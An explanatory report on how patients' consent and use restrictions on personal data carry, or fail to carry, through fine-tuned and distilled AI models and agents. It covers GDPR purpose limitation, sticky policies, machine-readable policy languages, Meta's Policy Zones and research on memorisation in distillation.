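# Consent and use restrictions on personal data as it passes through chains of AI models and agents

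## Use restrictions on personal data and the paths it takes through AI systems

A use restriction is a limit on what someone may do with data, such as a permitted purpose, a ban on sharing or an expiry date. People set such limits when they hand over personal data for one purpose and not another, and data protection law, contracts and research ethics give many of these limits force. Most of these rules were developed for records, which people store, copy, send on and eventually delete. AI developers also train models on records, make new models from old ones, generate artificial records, and connect the results to software that acts with little supervision. An inherited restriction is a use restriction that binds someone who received the data, or something made from it, from an earlier holder. How far restrictions can pass down such a chain is both a technical and a legal question.

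Suppose a psychiatric hospital asks patients for permission to use recordings of their voices for clinical research, and many agree. The hospital's researchers use the recordings to build a model that estimates from speech whether a person has depression. A software firm then makes a smaller model with much the same abilities. The firm also has the hospital's model write transcripts of interviews with fictional patients, adds these to its own training data, and sells access to the smaller model online. An insurance company's AI agent, which handles applications, sends this service a recording of an applicant's phone call. The service returns an estimate of the applicant's risk of depression, and the insurer raises the premium. No patient agreed to let their recordings help an insurer set premiums, and the insurer never received any of those recordings.

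The example of the hospital and the insurer comes from Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2024), in which a philosopher and a legal scholar propose holding trained models to the purpose of their training data. The reuse they fear is realistic. One company offers employers software meant to recognise depressed job applicants by voice, according to heise online's *AI models*, an interview with the two scholars. And the UK Biobank, a British health research database, shared anonymised datasets with insurance providers, as Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier note. Neither case involves a hospital's model ending up with an insurer, but the first shows that there is a market for health predictions about individuals, and the second that data collected for health research can reach insurers.

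### From a recording to a tool call

A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. To train a model, developers repeatedly run examples through it, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and use an algorithm to adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The hospital's researchers take a general model that another company has already trained on speech and text, and continue training it on their own recordings, each paired with a diagnosis. The patients' data enters the chain at this step, which is called fine-tuning. The altered parameters can leave the hospital's servers even if the recordings stay there.

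Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce an example from its training data, such as a sentence in which a patient describes a family member's suicide. Researchers usually test for it by prompting the model with the example's opening words and checking whether it produces the rest.

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given record was in a model's training data. It commonly relies on models' tendency to fit their training examples better than comparable unseen ones. A successful test against the hospital's model would reveal that a particular person had been a psychiatric patient there.

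The firm makes its smaller model by distillation, in which its engineers train a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", here the hospital's model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. In soft distillation, the engineers fit the student directly to the teacher's predictions. For one recording, the hospital's model might put depression at 70 per cent, an anxiety disorder at 20 and neither at 10, and the engineers adjust the student until its figures come close. In hard distillation, they train the student on text that the teacher has generated. The firm needs access to the hospital's model and some speech to feed into it, but the speech doesn't have to come from patients.

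Synthetic data consists of records that a model generates to resemble real ones, such as the invented interviews. *Agentic Large Language Models* classes distillation as one form of synthetic data generation, where developers use a stronger model's output to pass its abilities on to another model. The two steps can therefore coincide, as they do when the firm carries out hard distillation by training its student on the interviews. The firm could also sell the interviews as a dataset, and the buyer would then hold records with no patient's name on them and perhaps no terms attached. The hospital's model and the firm's model are both derived models, meaning models made from another model.

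An agent carries out the last step. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), describes an AI agent as a system that uses language models to meet a goal. Here the insurer gives the agent the goal of assessing an application. The agent pursues it through tool calls, which are requests to outside programs or services such as a customer database, an email account, the firm's screening service or another agent. Navaie's *From Rights to Runtime* divides such a system into a planner that selects steps, a model that handles language, a memory that carries context from one turn to the next, and a gateway that tool calls pass through. Personal data enters when a user types something or the agent reads an internal file, and leaves when a tool call passes through the gateway. In the example, the agent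 sends out the applicant's recording and receives a depression score, which may then stay in its memory. The only personal data plainly visible in this exchange is the applicant's, and the patients' recordings affect it only through their earlier influence on the parameters.

### What European data protection law requires

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, applies to personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, called the data subject. A controller decides why and how to process the data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. Amendments to the GDPR are under negotiation. In October 2026, the member states' governments agreed on a position that would keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, published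 that month.

Under the purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b), a controller must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in a way that is incompatible with them. Further processing for scientific research does not count as incompatible under the same provision, as long as there are appropriate safeguards. A hospital can use this exception to move recordings of patients made during treatment into a study, but nobody can use it to move recordings from a study to an insurer's pricing department.

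For other changes of purpose, a controller must apply the test in Article 6(4) unless the data subject consents to the new purpose or a suitable law provides for it. The controller must consider, among other things, how the old and new purposes are linked, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the data subjects, and safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes and storing the key separately). If the hospital had wanted to give the recordings themselves to an insurer, almost every factor would have counted against it. The purposes have little in common, the patients were speaking to the institution that treats them, health data is specially protected under Article 9, and patients could be refused a policy as a result. But the test covers the processing of personal data, and it is a separate question whether a model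 trained on the recordings is personal data.

A data subject may withdraw consent at any time under Article 7(3), and the controller must make withdrawing as easy as consenting. Withdrawal affects only future processing, so anything the hospital lawfully did earlier based on consent, including a completed fine-tuning run, remains lawful. Article 17 then requires the controller to erase the data without undue delay if the processing was based on consent and has no other legal ground. Research again has an exception, to the extent that erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it.

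Under Article 19, a controller that erases or corrects data, or formally restricts its processing, must tell each recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this proves impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the data subject asks, the controller must also name the recipients. The wording leaves gaps in a long chain. Withdrawing consent does not trigger the duty by itself, so a hospital that keeps a recording under the research exception may not have to tell anyone. The duty also covers only recipients of personal data, so it may not extend to a firm that received only access to a model.

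Article 6(1) lists six legal bases for processing personal data: consent, a contract with the data subject, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, and the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party. Processing health data also requires a justification under Article 9, where explicit consent is one of several options. A public hospital might therefore base a study on a public-interest task and a research statute, but still ask patients for consent because research ethics requires it. If a patient later withdraws from the study, Article 7(3) does not apply, because it covers only processing based on consent.

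Contracts can also restrict use. If the firm works as the hospital's processor, Article 28 requires a contract under which the firm acts only on the hospital's documented instructions, deletes or returns the personal data when the work ends, and imposes the same data protection obligations on any subcontractor. The restrictions therefore pass in full from the hospital to the firm and its subcontractors. If the firm starts to determine its own purposes, such as by building a product for insurers, it becomes a controller for that processing and is directly responsible for it. The hospital can also write limits into a licence for the model, whether or not the model counts as personal data, though a licence ordinarily binds only those who accept it. An ethics committee's conditions bind the researchers who applied to it, and the insurer is several steps removed from those researchers.

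### Record, influence and use

A restriction on patients' data can govern the record itself, the record's influence on a model, or the use of that model. A consent form that is clear about one of these may leave the others unspecified.

The record is the recording itself, with its copies and transcripts. Training influence is the difference that a record made to a model. If *A* is the training procedure, *D* the set of recordings and *x* one patient's recording, the influence of *x* is the difference between *A*(*D*) and *A*(*D* without *x*). Training involves chance, so the comparison is strictly between the models that the procedure tends to produce in each case. Memorisation is the crudest form of influence, where the model can recite *x* only if *x* was in the training set. Most influence is much harder to see. One patient's recording among thousands may barely change the model's estimates,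 although the recordings together give the model the ability that the insurer pays for. Use is what people do with the trained model, such as studying depression or pricing an insurance policy.

Suppose the hospital's consent form contained three promises: the recordings will stay inside the hospital, no model in use will reflect the data of a patient who has withdrawn, and the models will be used only for clinical research. The hospital could break any one of these promises while keeping the other two.

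| What happens | Record | Influence | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody withdraws. The hospital keeps the recordings and licenses the model to the firm, which serves the insurer. | Kept | Kept | Broken |
| A patient withdraws. The hospital deletes the recording and goes on using the old model for clinical research. | Kept | Broken | Kept |
| The hospital sends recordings to an outside transcription company, but uses the model only for clinical research. | Broken | Kept | Kept |
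| A patient withdraws. The hospital deletes the recording, retrains without it, and licenses the new model to the firm for the insurer's use. | Kept | Kept | Broken |

Data protection law has difficulty with the licence to the firm. In the version that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe, the training data and the model are both anonymous, so the GDPR does not restrict the transfer. It applies again when the insurer scores an applicant, but it then protects the applicant. Article 22 gives applicants a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. One exception is explicit consent, which applicants often have to give to get the policy. The patients, to whom the hospital broke its promise, have no obvious standing in the exchange.

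Retraining the model without one patient's data does not solve this problem. The retrained model can still detect depression because it learned from the other patients, and the insurer still buys that ability, as in the last row of the table. Machine unlearning aims to change a trained model so that it matches one retrained without the deleted data, so it could at best leave the hospital in the same position.

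### Consent given once, to one party

The GDPR defines consent as specific and informed, so someone must be able to tell the patient what will happen to their data. On the day of the recording, the hospital can name itself and its study, but not a firm it has not yet dealt with or that firm's customers. Article 13 requires the hospital to inform patients before it processes their data for a new purpose, but the engineers who distil the model have no contact with the patients and may not know which hospital the patients came from.

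Agents add steps that nobody planned. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a three-day workshop at which thirty experts discussed the risks of such systems. They argue that existing mechanisms treat consent as a single event in which an individual authorises one service for one stated purpose. An agent, however, may split a task into branches and retry steps that fail. In their example, an agent gives the user's address to a restaurant, the booking fails, and the agent tries another restaurant, but the first one keeps the address. The insurer's agent could do the same with an applicant's voice if one screening service timed out and it tried a second. This is expert judgement, and the workshop did not measure how often such leaks occur, but a failed request is enough to cause one.

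Personal data often moves through AI systems without a person making a decision at any point. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*, a law firm's commentary on the Spanish guidance, gives the example of an instruction to reschedule every client meeting affected by a new travel policy. That one instruction can set off calendar access, searches across several systems and outgoing messages, all involving personal data. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, observes in *Digital Regulation* that an organisation will find it hard to justify its compliance with purpose limitation if it cannot reconstruct where the data went.

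Asking for permission at every step would probably make consent little more than a formality. Jenkins and colleagues cite cookie banners, which taught people to click without reading. They suggest that an agent might ask only when it departs from its expected path, and that highly sensitive decisions might require the user to authenticate. The threshold for asking remains an open question. They also warn that consent without a defined scope can spread from agent to agent indefinitely, involving people with parties they never meant to authorise.

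If a patient withdraws consent while the firm is halfway through distilling the model, the problem is harder still. The hospital stops using the recording and, if no exception applies, erases it, but the recording still influences its fine-tuned model. The firm has a half-trained student model and a stock of invented interviews. Unless the fine-tuned model or the interviews count as personal data, Article 19 doesn't require the hospital to tell the firm anything, so distillation continues.

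Withdrawing consent is somewhat more effective where the data itself has moved, because there is something to delete. If the applicant withdraws consent during the insurer's assessment, another agent may continue as though the consent still held, and downstream services may already have stored the recording. Navaie lists the places that an erasure has to reach in an agent system: transcripts, summaries, embeddings (numerical encodings of content that software can search), caches, partner tools, analytics and backups. Responsibility can also shift along the chain. A screening service that only scores the recording on the insurer's instructions is a processor, but if it keeps the recording to improve its own product, it becomes a controller for that purpose. Navaie proposes that the system issue a receipt for the deletion only after the downstream holders have confirmed it. To confirm it, each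 holder must match the request to something it stores. The firm that distilled the hospital's model cannot do this for a patient's request, because it received neither recordings nor a list of patients.

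## Attaching permitted purposes to data in machine-readable form

The hospital wrote its promises to patients into a consent form, which software generally cannot interpret. An engineer who opens the folder of recordings two years later finds only audio files, and a program that copies the folder to another server cannot check the form. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists have developed ways to write use restrictions that software can read, and to keep those restrictions with the data.

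### Sticky policies

A sticky policy is a machine-readable set of conditions that travels with the data it governs. Pearson and Casassa Mont, in *Sticky Policies*, credit the idea to a 2002 paper by Karjoth and colleagues, which gave no method for fixing a policy firmly to data. Their own method, developed at HP Labs, uses encryption. In their example, a patient allows a hospital to pass a health record to research teams only, wants them to delete it after three years, and wants a notification whenever someone passes it on. The procedure has five steps:

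1. The patient's software writes the policy, generates a random key and encrypts the record with that key.
2. The software computes a hash of the policy, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. It joins the hash to the key, encrypts the pair so that only a chosen trusted authority can open it, and adds the patient's digital signature. It then sends the recipient the encrypted record, the policy and this sealed package.
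3. The recipient cannot read the record yet, so it forwards the policy and the sealed package to the trusted authority.
4. The authority checks the policy against the hash and then checks the recipient. It may demand a signed promise to follow the policy, consult a blacklist, or verify remotely what software the recipient is running.
5. If the recipient passes, the authority sends it the key, encrypted so that nobody else can use it, and logs the promise and the release. The recipient decrypts the record.

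The authority could be a consumer organisation, a certification body or a program the patient controls. If the recipient wants to pass the record on, the same procedure applies to the next recipient. Each holder inherits the original conditions, which stay in force, and may add more.

Until decryption, the guarantees are fairly strong. The recipient cannot read the record without the key, and cannot swap the policy for a more permissive one without the mismatch showing. These guarantees depend on the authority that handles every key. If it goes offline, nobody can decrypt the data, and if an attacker takes it over, the policies no longer protect the data. Pearson and Casassa Mont suggest splitting each key among several authorities, so that a minimum number of them must cooperate to rebuild it. *Beyond Centralized Policy Decision Points* (Nazir, Rehmani and colleagues, 2026) instead distributes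 the decision to release the data. Independent nodes each evaluate the policy and sign a verdict, and the system releases the data only if a strict majority approves. In tests on requests derived from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, compromised nodes could not release a record by signing false approvals when they were too few to form a majority.

After decryption, the recipient holds an ordinary file and can copy it, send it to an insurer or train a model on it. In Pearson and Casassa Mont's words, "the binding is broken". Deletion after three years now depends on the recipient keeping its promise. The log can help prove a breach that someone has already discovered, but it doesn't record what the recipient did with the file. Pearson and Casassa Mont considered combining their scheme with operating systems that protect data after decryption, but found that the available options scaled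 poorly or made unrealistic demands on the recipient's equipment. In an earlier paper, *Towards Accountable Management of Privacy and Identity Information* (2003), Casassa Mont, Pearson and Bramhall promised enforcement that was "strong but not impregnable".

Nazir and colleagues give a recent example of the same limit from BayCare, an American hospital group. Someone opened a patient's electronic record with the credentials of a medical practice that had legitimate access for continuity of care. The patient then heard from a person who had photographs of her printed records and a video of the electronic one. A majority vote would not have helped if every node had correctly approved the practice's request.

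*Sticky Policies*, an entry in the Privacy Patterns catalogue of privacy designs, points out that a policy is also hard to change later, because copies may already exist in many places. EnCoRe, a British research project to which Pearson and Casassa Mont contributed, tried to solve this with a registry of where each person's data had gone. When someone changed their consent, the system sent the change to every organisation in the registry. Like the notification duty in Article 19 of the GDPR, such a registry could miss a company that received only a model.

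### Purpose-based access control

Requesting a key for every record is cumbersome when staff query the same data all day. According to *CamFlow* (2015), a paper on data sharing in cloud services, organisations tend to enforce sticky policies only at particular points, such as the boundary between two organisations. Inside a database, purpose-based access control can enforce similar restrictions with less effort.

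Ordinary access control determines who may read a table. Under purpose-based access control, each query must also state a purpose, which the database compares with the purposes attached to the data. Administrators can attach purposes to a whole table, a column, a row or a single cell. If 940 of a hospital's 1,000 patients allow depression research and 700 allow teaching, a query for all patients' records returns 940 records when the stated purpose is depression research and 700 when it is teaching. Purposes usually form a tree, so permission for medical research also covers depression research, unless the patient has excluded it.

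The database cannot check what a user intends to do with the data. A researcher who also advises an insurer can enter "depression research" as the purpose and use the results for something else. Administrators can limit this by allowing each role or program only certain purposes, so that the billing software cannot retrieve data under a research purpose. But the researcher's results leave the database as an ordinary file, and the restriction is lost unless another system copies the labels onto that file.

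### Languages for use restrictions

If an administrator invents a label such as "research", another organisation may take it to include product development. Shared languages are meant to prevent such misunderstandings.

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) is a machine-readable language for stating how an asset, such as a file, may be used. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, made it an official recommendation in 2018. An ODRL policy names the asset and contains three kinds of rule: permissions, prohibitions and duties. A rule can have constraints, each consisting of a property, an operator and a value, such as "purpose is research" or "date is before 2030". ODRL was first developed for licensing digital media. Developers of data spaces, in which organisations exchange data on agreed terms, now use it to write offers and contracts. Its general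 vocabulary has few terms for data protection.

The Data Privacy Vocabulary, or DPV, supplies those terms. A W3C community group maintains it, but the group's reports are not W3C standards. Version 2.3 contains 9,982 concepts, according to the W3C Data Privacy Vocabularies and Controls Community Group's *Changelog for DPV 2.3* (2026), though more than half are locations. The release added terms for model fine-tuning, for healthcare research and for whether a new purpose is compatible with an old one. It also narrowed the meaning of an existing purpose, "service provision". A label can remain on data for decades, so it should state which version of the vocabulary it uses. Otherwise, a later reader may apply a different restriction from the one the patient accepted. HealthData@EU, the European Union's infrastructure for reusing health data, has adopted DPV's categories of personal data for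 describing datasets.

A consent receipt gives people a copy of what they agreed to. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) based its 2023 specification, ISO/IEC TS 27560, on an early one published by the Kantara Initiative, an industry group. *Implementing ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 Consent Records and Receipts for GDPR and DGA* (Pandit, Lindquist and Krog, 2024) explains that an organisation's consent record has four parts: details of the record itself, the processing (including purposes and storage periods), the parties, and events such as giving or withdrawing consent. A receipt can reproduce all of this, but the only mandatory fields are an identifier and the format version, so a hospital could issue a valid receipt that doesn't mention a purpose. The record alone cannot establish that the consent was valid, because that depends partly on what the patient saw and understood.

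Pandit and colleagues call receipts underused and note that no law requires them. According to ISO27001security, a website on security standards, the ISO document is a technical specification, a step below a full international standard, and ISO has made it free to download. The specification does not define a protocol for exchanging records, so two organisations that follow it may still be unable to read each other's files automatically. A revision had reached committee draft by July 2026, according to StandICT.eu's *Privacy technologies*.

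Under IEEE 7012, a standard also called MyTerms, the individual proposes the terms. The engineering association IEEE (2026) published it in January 2026 and offers it free of charge. A person, or software acting for them, picks a standard agreement from a list kept by a neutral non-business organisation. If the other side accepts, both sign and keep matching records. The standard does not cover negotiation over terms. InfoQ's news report on the launch, *MyTerms* (2026), describes a sample agreement that covers contributing data for "AI training and operations". Acceptance creates a contract, which gives these terms more legal force than a label in a database, but like a model licence, the contract binds only those who accept it.

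Adoption of IEEE 7012 depends on companies agreeing to sign. Article 88b of the proposed Digital Omnibus, the package that contains the GDPR amendments, would have helped machine-readable choices more generally by requiring websites to recognise choices that people's software sends automatically. In June 2026 the presidency of the Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed the article from the draft, citing doubts about the evidence and technical difficulties. *Hey Europe* (Searls, 2026) reports this and argues for restoring the article, but Searls is not a neutral source because he chairs the group that wrote IEEE 7012. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position when he wrote in September.

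### One clause of the hospital's consent

Suppose a patient agrees that the hospital's research group may use a recording for healthcare research before the end of 2029, as long as it informs the patient of each use, and may not give the recording to anyone else. In ODRL, with a purpose from DPV's draft health extension, the clause could look like this (without the header that defines the abbreviations):

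```
{
  "@type": "Agreement",
  "uid": "hospital:consent-417",
  "conflict": "prohibit",
  "target": "hospital:recording-417",
  "assigner": "hospital:patient-417",
  "assignee": "hospital:research-group",
  "permission": [{
    "action": "use",
    "constraint": [
      { "leftOperand": "purpose",
        "operator": "isA",
        "rightOperand": "sector-health:HealthcareScientificResearch" },
      { "leftOperand": "dateTime",
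        "operator": "lt",
        "rightOperand": { "@value": "2029-12-31", "@type": "xsd:date" } }
    ],
    "duty": [{
      "action": "inform",
      "informedParty": "hospital:patient-417"
    }]
  }],
  "prohibition": [{ "action": "distribute" }]
}
```

The "target" is the recording, and the "assigner" grants rights to the "assignee". The "isA" operator lets the group use the recording for any narrower kind of healthcare research. The "conflict" line means that a prohibition overrides any permission it conflicts with.

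A program can check the date and the recipient on its own, but it has to rely on the purpose that the research group enters. Fine-tuning a model on the recording for healthcare research seems to fall under "use". However, the policy's target is the recording, so it doesn't limit what happens to the finished model or who may use it. The hospital could write a second policy with the model as its target, but ODRL has no general rule that would create one automatically when someone trains a model.

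### Merging data with different restrictions

Research usually combines many people's data, so software needs a rule for the result. The cautious rule is that a purpose is permitted only if every source permits it, while all prohibitions and duties carry over. If record *i* has permitted purposes *P*ᵢ, prohibitions *F*ᵢ and duties *D*ᵢ, the merged dataset has

*P* = *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ

*F* = *F*₁ ∪ *F*₂ ∪ … ∪ *F*ₙ

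*D* = *D*₁ ∪ *D*₂ ∪ … ∪ *D*ₙ

The symbol ∩ means the items that all the sets share, and ∪ means the items in any of them. The table applies the rule to three patients.

| | Permitted purposes | Prohibitions | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | Depression research, teaching | Sharing outside the hospital | Delete by end of 2029 |
| Patient B | Depression research, product development | None | Inform B of each use |
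| Patient C | Depression research, teaching | Use by insurers | Delete by end of 2028 |
| Merged dataset | Depression research | Sharing outside the hospital, use by insurers | Delete by end of 2028, inform B of each use |

The software must account for how purposes relate. If patient A had permitted "medical research" and patient B "depression research", comparing only the words would show no shared purpose, even though both patients permit depression research. Duties can also conflict. If one patient's terms require deletion after three years and another study's rules require keeping all data for ten, no merged dataset can satisfy both.

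The rule becomes very restrictive when many people are involved. Suppose each of 1,000 patients independently allows a purpose with probability 0.99. The probability that all of them allow it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. With 69 patients, it is about one half. To have a 95 per cent chance that all 1,000 allow the purpose, the hospital would need a refusal rate of about one in 20,000.

The hospital can avoid this by removing the recordings of patients who refuse before merging. On average it loses ten recordings and keeps 990, a small loss for one purpose. But refusals may not be random. If patients with a stigmatised diagnosis refuse more often, a model trained on the remaining recordings may work less well for people with that diagnosis. The alternative is to keep a separate pool for each set of permissions, but ten optional purposes allow 1,024 combinations, more than there are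 patients. Real choices are less varied because people's answers tend to go together, and the hospital can offer a few standard packages instead of ten separate boxes. Both solutions require the hospital to sort the recordings by permission before merging them.

### Purpose labels at Meta

Meta applies a version of this rule across much of its infrastructure. Its system, Policy Zones, uses information-flow control, which tracks labels on data through a program and blocks flows that the labels forbid. Meta (2024) says it previously relied on access lists and on checks written into individual programs. With access lists, engineers had to store data for different purposes separately, and both methods required frequent audits as the code changed.

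Meta (2025) describes how the system handles data about messages, such as delivery times. An engineer attaches the label MESSAGING_DATA at the point where the company collects this data. When an engineer later writes a query that counts the messages each user sends per day, a program analyses the query to find which tables it reads and writes. Another program checks whether the purpose is allowed and whether the output table has the same label. If either check fails, the system blocks the query or helps the engineer correct it. In general, restrictions on the output must be at least as strict as those on its sources. Some checks also cover whether individual users have consented to a purpose.

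According to Meta, Policy Zones controls access to millions of datasets, analyses tens of millions of data flows a day and performs trillions of consent checks an hour. Integrating it with the company's systems took years. A single complex requirement could involve hundreds or thousands of engineers, and the checks used too much computing power to be practical until redesigns made them ten times more efficient. Meta does not report what the system cost or how many forbidden flows it has missed. Its account shows that purpose labels can work at very large scale, at least within one company that controls its own software and has the resources to do the work.

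Coverage is incomplete. The system has difficulty tracking data through programs written in general-purpose languages, so Meta still keeps some of that processing separate. Systems without Policy Zones continue to use the older checks.

Labels can also spread too far, which engineers call label creep. If a query reads a labelled table for a trivial reason, its output gets the label, and so does everything made from that output. Meta therefore permits "reclassification", which stops a label from spreading further when the data is no longer sensitive. Depending on the label, the justification may be a review by human experts or a method such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change a computation's output. A mistaken reclassification is serious because the system then treats everything downstream as unrestricted.

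Meta's first policy language could express complicated rules, but engineers found it very hard to work out why the system had blocked a flow. The company replaced it with simple labels with no hierarchy and left the finer distinctions to reclassification. This is some evidence that organisations won't use ODRL and DPV in all their detail. A hospital with a small technical staff might do better with five labels that everyone understands.

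### Why labels do not survive training intact

Meta extends Policy Zones to AI training. When a training job reads labelled data, the job gets the data's label and passes it to the model and any intermediate files. A spam filter trained on message data therefore has the label MESSAGING_DATA, and any later job that loads the filter to train it further gets the label too. Engineers can override labels the system infers. Meta compares this approach to checking a database query as a whole instead of each row it reads. The label therefore applies to the entire model and does not distinguish between the people whose data was used to train it.

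The reason lies in how training adjusts the parameters. In the simplest version, each step applies the average of the changes that would reduce the error on each of *B* recordings:

θ_new = θ_old − η × (1/*B*) × Σ ∇ℓ(θ_old, *x*ᵢ)

θ stands for all the parameters, η for the step size, and ∇ℓ(θ_old, *x*ᵢ) for the gradient, the direction in which the error on recording *x*ᵢ increases fastest. One recording can slightly change millions of parameters, each of which also changes in response to other recordings. The next step starts from the changed values, so the first recording also affects how the model learns from later ones. Software can find patient 417's row in a database and read its label, but the parameters have no field for patient 417, and an ordinary training run does not record which part of each parameter's value came from which patient. Provenance records can document which datasets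 went into the model, but they do not separate the patients' contributions inside it.

A label on the whole model has to follow the merging rule. Suppose the hospital removes the data of all patients who refused before training and labels the model "clinical research only". If one patient later withdraws permission for research, strictly applying the rule leaves the model with no permitted purpose. If the hospital keeps the old label, the model continues to reflect a recording from a patient who has withdrawn. Before training, the hospital could have solved this by deleting one row.

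Even a correct label on the model restricts use only if software checks it. If the hospital gives its model to the firm, the label is just text stored beside the parameter file, and the firm's software can load the parameters without reading the label. If the firm instead distils the model over the internet, it never receives the labelled file.

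## What fine-tuning and distillation pass on from restricted data

The hospital's label can disappear when the firm loads the hospital's model, but the changes that the patients' recordings made to the parameters remain. If the firm fine-tunes that model, the new version starts with everything the original retained, whereas a student model distilled from it receives only what its outputs reveal. Studies disagree about how much the outputs reveal.

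### What fine-tuning keeps

In full fine-tuning, training can change every parameter. Many developers use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. If *W*₀ is a matrix of original parameters, the new matrix is

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*) × *BA*

*B* and *A* are two narrow matrices that training adjusts, α sets the strength of the addition, and *r* is the rank, which controls the adapter's size. If *W*₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8 holds 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many.

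If the firm fine-tunes the hospital's model with a LoRA adapter, it erases nothing. Anyone who has the adapter as a separate file can remove it and recover the hospital's model exactly, along with any sentence that model can reproduce. Full fine-tuning can't be undone this way, and it may overwrite more. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which LoRA often learned new tasks less well than full fine-tuning but forgot less. That work concerned general knowledge and abilities, so it is only indirect evidence about memorised records.

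A model can also output data from a fine-tuning stage almost unchanged. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo 2, a language model whose developers published its training data. They prompted the model with only the markers that open a conversation and a user's turn. Developers introduce the user marker late in training, so it tends to prompt text like the examples used at that stage. They collected a million outputs and compared them with the 939,000 examples from one fine-tuning stage, using software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning.

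Many outputs were near-copies. In one, the model reproduced a multiple-choice maths problem with its solution and changed little except the four wrong answers. A character-by-character comparison would have missed it, and Barbero and colleagues estimate that such comparisons undercount extractable data by a factor of at least ten. A high similarity score does not prove that a particular example was the source, because common kinds of maths problem appear in many similar versions. But a transcript with one street name changed could reveal as much about a patient as an exact copy.

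The extracted text was also useful for training. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 extracted examples and compared it with the same model trained on the original data. The version trained on extracted data scored 78 per cent on a test of school mathematics, against 74 per cent for the other. Both scored about 61 per cent on a broad knowledge test, but the version trained on extracted data was much worse at following instructions, scoring 50 per cent against 66. Barbero and colleagues conclude that distillation can amount to training indirectly on the teacher's original dataset. Their method requires control over the opening markers, which users of closed online services normally lack, so the hospital would be more exposed if it handed over the model's parameters than if it answered queries on its own servers.

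One stage of training can make data from another easier to extract. OLMo 2 was more likely to reproduce examples if similar ones had appeared earlier in its training. In a second model, reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers rather than imitation of text, raised the probability of some training questions from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. A firm that fine-tunes the hospital's model on similar interviews might therefore make the patients' words easier to extract. Barbero and colleagues did not test this scenario, and their data were mostly exercises and instructions, with no medical records.

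### Soft and hard distillation

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, it gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score *z*ᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T* is the temperature. At *T* = 1 these are the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher temperature makes them more even. At *T* = 2, the hospital model's earlier figures for a recording (70 per cent depression, 20 per cent an anxiety disorder, 10 per cent neither) become about 52, 28 and 20 per cent, so the less likely answers have more influence on what the student learns.

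In soft distillation, engineers adjust the student to reduce this loss:

*L*_soft = *T*² × Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(teacher) × log [*p*ᵢ(teacher) / *p*ᵢ(student)]

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero only when they match. The factor *T*² compensates for the smaller training steps that a higher temperature would otherwise produce.

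In hard distillation, engineers train the student to predict each token of the teacher's text *y* from the ones before:

*L*_hard = −Σₜ log *p*(student)(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

If the teacher always gives its most likely answer, the student learns "depression" for this recording and nothing about the 20 per cent probability the teacher gave anxiety. Soft distillation therefore conveys more per example, but it requires the teacher's probabilities, which online services often withhold, while hard distillation needs only the teacher's text.

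### How much text the student can recite

Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*. They used models from Pythia, an open family of language models. They fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion parameters on a million 256-token passages of web text, then distilled it into a student with 1.4 billion parameters, using the soft loss at *T* = 2. For comparison, they fine-tuned a baseline of the student's size on the same passages without distillation.

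To test memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly. The teacher did so for 0.33 per cent of the passages, the baseline for 0.17 per cent and the student for 0.07 per cent. The pattern also held in two other model families, where the gap between teacher and student was much wider.

| Passages memorised per 10,000 | Student | Baseline | Teacher |
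|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 7 | 17 | 33 |
| OLMo-2 | 9 | 40 | 890 |
| Qwen-3 | 26 | 86 | 345 |

The Pythia student memorised only 18 (0.9 per cent) of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the baseline had not. It memorised 706 passages in total, almost all of which both other models had also memorised. These were mostly repetitive passages that a file-compression program could shrink a great deal.

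Borkar and colleagues attribute the reduction to the soft loss. Ordinary training pushes a model to put high probability on the exact next token, even when the passage is hard to predict. A small model can often do this only by storing the passage. Under the soft loss, it can spread its probability over several tokens and still score fairly well. Their measurements fit this account. On passages that the baseline reproduced and the student did not, both models' predictions were uncertain, but only the baseline gave the exact wording a high probability.

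The passages that a student will memorise are also predictable. A simple classifier picked out every memorised passage in the researchers' tests, using only each passage's compressibility and how well the teacher predicted it. When the researchers removed those 706 passages and distilled again, the new student memorised only four passages, none of which the first student had memorised. A hospital could screen its transcripts this way, but it would have to repeat the screening for each kind of student, because Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models trained on the same passages had no memorised passage in common.

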